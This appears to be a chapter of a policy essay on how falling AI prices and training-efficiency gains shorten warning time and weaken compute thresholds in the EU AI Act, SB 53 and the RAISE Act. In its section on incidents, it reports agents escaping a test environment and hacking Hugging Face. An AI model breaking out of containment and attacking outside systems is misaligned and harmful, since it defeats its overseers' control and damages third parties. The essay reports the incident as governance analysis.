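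Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use this time to build defenses, because trying to restrict access to a fixed capability forever would be invasive and ineffective. She compares such restrictions to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil.

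Restrictions work better when they target the frontier. Export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many organizations build the largest computing clusters. Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The warning-time formula applies only to the second kind.

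Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a time, or by forecasting a capability before it arrives. A reliable forecast six months ahead would add half a year to the 2.7 years in the example. Defenders could use the time to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

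The length of the buffer also depends on how developers improve their models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what happens if most of the gains come from using more computation each time a model runs. The first human-level systems could then cost more than human workers, which would give researchers time to study them and governments time to see demonstrations before the systems changed much. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. In the formula, every tenfold increase in the first price adds 0.9 years of warning at the 13-fold rate.

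Expensive inference would also make stolen or published model parameters less dangerous, because anyone who had them would still have to pay to run the model. But Ord notes that richer users could buy better answers, so the extra time would mainly protect against attackers with small budgets.

### How efficiency erodes computation thresholds

Several laws use the amount of computation spent on training to determine which models they regulate. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third in Illinois. All three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

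Better training methods push a fixed capability below these lines. The time this takes follows the same formula as the price, with operations in place of dollars:

years above the threshold = ln(C₀/threshold) / ln(annual efficiency gain).

Here C₀ is the computation the capability first required. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, a capability that first required 10²⁷ operations drops below 10²⁶ after 1.3 years and below 10²⁵ after 2.6 years. At the 2.8-fold gain from their 2024 study, these drops take 2.2 and 4.5 years. The laws still apply to the original model, but not to a later one that does the same things with less training computation.

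The number of chips needed shrinks too. An H100 working at 40% of its full speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At $3.10 per chip-hour, the rent is about $215 million. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, about 900 of the same chips could match the result in the same time for $6 million. This assumes that everyone learns the better methods, but leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret.

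Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are already below the state thresholds, although the laws may still apply to the company because of its larger models. backslashN points to a related problem for international agreements. The proposed Plan A would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. That assumption fails once a cluster too small to monitor can run those algorithms dangerously.

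Longer reasoning weakens thresholds in another way. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts each tenfold increase in inference as worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much inference would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, though its training compute would remain below every threshold. The rule assumes that performance keeps rising with more inference, but with many methods it doesn't.

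### Revising the thresholds

Legislators expected some of this. As adopted, the EU law lets the European Commission change the threshold as technology improves and designate models below it that have comparable capabilities. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

To keep covering the same capability at a sixfold yearly gain, a legislature would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The law would then cover more small developers each year. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection to a proposed 10²⁵ cutoff, warning that compliance costs could give better-funded companies an advantage.

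The article puts the cutoff about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations it associates with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure suggests a much smaller gap, less than tenfold for most of its 2026 models. But the objection still applies to developers that match old capabilities on small budgets. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that reproduces a dangerous capability two years later may fall below both the revenue and computation thresholds.

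The laws can also miss incidents at companies they do cover. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold concerns the kind of incident, so changing the 10²⁶ figure would not have made the hack reportable. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

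### What regulators could use instead

Regulators could test what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose their risk practices and the state checks their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents. It treats which companies to cover as a choice the state still has to make.

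A model that fails a test may later pass it with better tools or more time to reason, so regulators need to repeat tests after release. Applying a computation threshold does not require interpreting test results, and before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computation it will use. Regulators could therefore use a low threshold to choose which models to test, and use the test results to decide which duties apply.

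In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose another approach, in which companies log all their chip-hours by purpose and publish the totals. In their example, a company agreeing to slow down cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computation to 20%. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to hide its research.

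Company-wide logs would include training runs that fall below a per-model threshold, but efficiency gains would still weaken the limit. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, 20% of a company's computation would achieve after about eight months what 66% did at the start. Having less computation for experiments should slow those gains, but nobody knows by how much. A regulator would need to combine the logs with a measure of capability, such as pretraining loss (with the drawbacks Kaplan describes), or with Anthropic's proposed measure of how much AI research is done by AI.

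To track misuse risk, regulators could apply the threshold method to a dangerous task and repeat the search every quarter. The search should include open-weight models with their safeguards removed, since attackers can remove those safeguards. The result would reflect gains from training, inference and price cuts, which a training threshold leaves out. Regulators might have to keep the details secret, because a public list would also help attackers choose a model.

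### When the warning fails

The formula gives almost no warning time for a capability that is already cheap when it first appears. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that first costs $20 will cost $10 about three months later. Much recent software work was cheap from the start. For example, GPT-5 solved one- to two-hour tasks for a median of $1.29. Toner raises the possibility that a new technique could make widely available models much better at hacking, in which case the capability would be cheap and widespread on the day someone discovered the technique.

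Developers can also use expensive inference to train a cheaper model before release. Ord describes a cycle in which a model reasons at length, a new model learns to give the same answers without the reasoning, and the process repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game Go this way and within three days beat an earlier champion program 100 games to none. Ord doesn't know whether the cycle would improve language models as much. If it did, the expensive stage would happen inside the company, and the public would see only the cheaper model.

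Unreleased models have no price, so a company's internal use of them creates a gap even without such a cycle. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

The effect of a delayed release on oversight depends on whom the company tells about the model. Suppose a company keeps a model private for six months. Telling defenders what the model can do gives them six months to prepare before attackers can buy access. If the company tells nobody, the public's warning starts six months late, and the company may already have used the model to build a stronger one. Ord points out that the EU threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys a model, so he recommends that companies disclose their current capabilities and plans.

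Price cuts shorten the warning time without notice. An 80% cut, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 Luna, would immediately reduce a 2.7-year warning to 2.1 years. A student model that costs a tenth as much as its teacher would shorten the warning by almost 11 months. Prices usually fall in steps, so a regulator that waits for a steady decline may see most of the fall at once. It makes more sense to start preparing when a capability first appears, whatever its price.

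The formula fails most seriously when a single use can cause the harm. A price of $10,000 prevents millions of casual attempts, but it doesn't stop a government or criminal group willing to spend $1 million on one attack. Putting that budget into the formula as P₁ gives −1.8 years at the 13-fold rate, which means the attacker could already afford the capability when it first went on sale. For such attackers, safeguards and control over who gets access matter much more than the price. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, usually less than a year, is then a better estimate of the warning time.

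### Do cheaper defenses make up for it?

Defenders can buy the same cheap labor. Scanning a million software packages for flaws at $100 each costs $100 million. If the price falls 13-fold each year, the same scan costs about $600,000 two years later, and a public agency could do it for everyone. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers can use their best models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

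Monitoring also gets cheaper. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn to recognize normal activity and known attacks, such as phishing and malicious DNA designs. They would flag anything unusual and begin to contain it before people noticed.

If the prices of attack and defense fall at the same rate, the price change alone gives neither side a relative advantage. But an attacker may need only one flaw in one system, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere, and installation often depends on people and old equipment. If a hospital takes three years to replace a vulnerable device, a 2.7-year warning is too short, even if scanning for the flaw is cheap.

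False alarms create a similar bottleneck. A monitor that checks a billion conversations a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand produces a million false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take people about 83,000 hours a day. Cheaper tokens don't reduce this number, though a more accurate monitor would. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some defenses would need access to private messages, or permission to act on sensitive networks without human approval.

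A seller can monitor how a model is used only while the seller runs it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models cheap enough to run on local hardware remove the chance to detect misuse or enforce safeguards. Other checks remain possible. A DNA supplier can screen an order even if the customer designed the sequence on a private computer, and a bank can block a suspicious payment.

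The case for relying on cheaper defenses is therefore strongest in software, where defenders can test a fix quickly and send it to many users at once. It is much weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even with a very capable protein model, it may not be easy to find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where defense is slow, they suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict a capability before it spreads.
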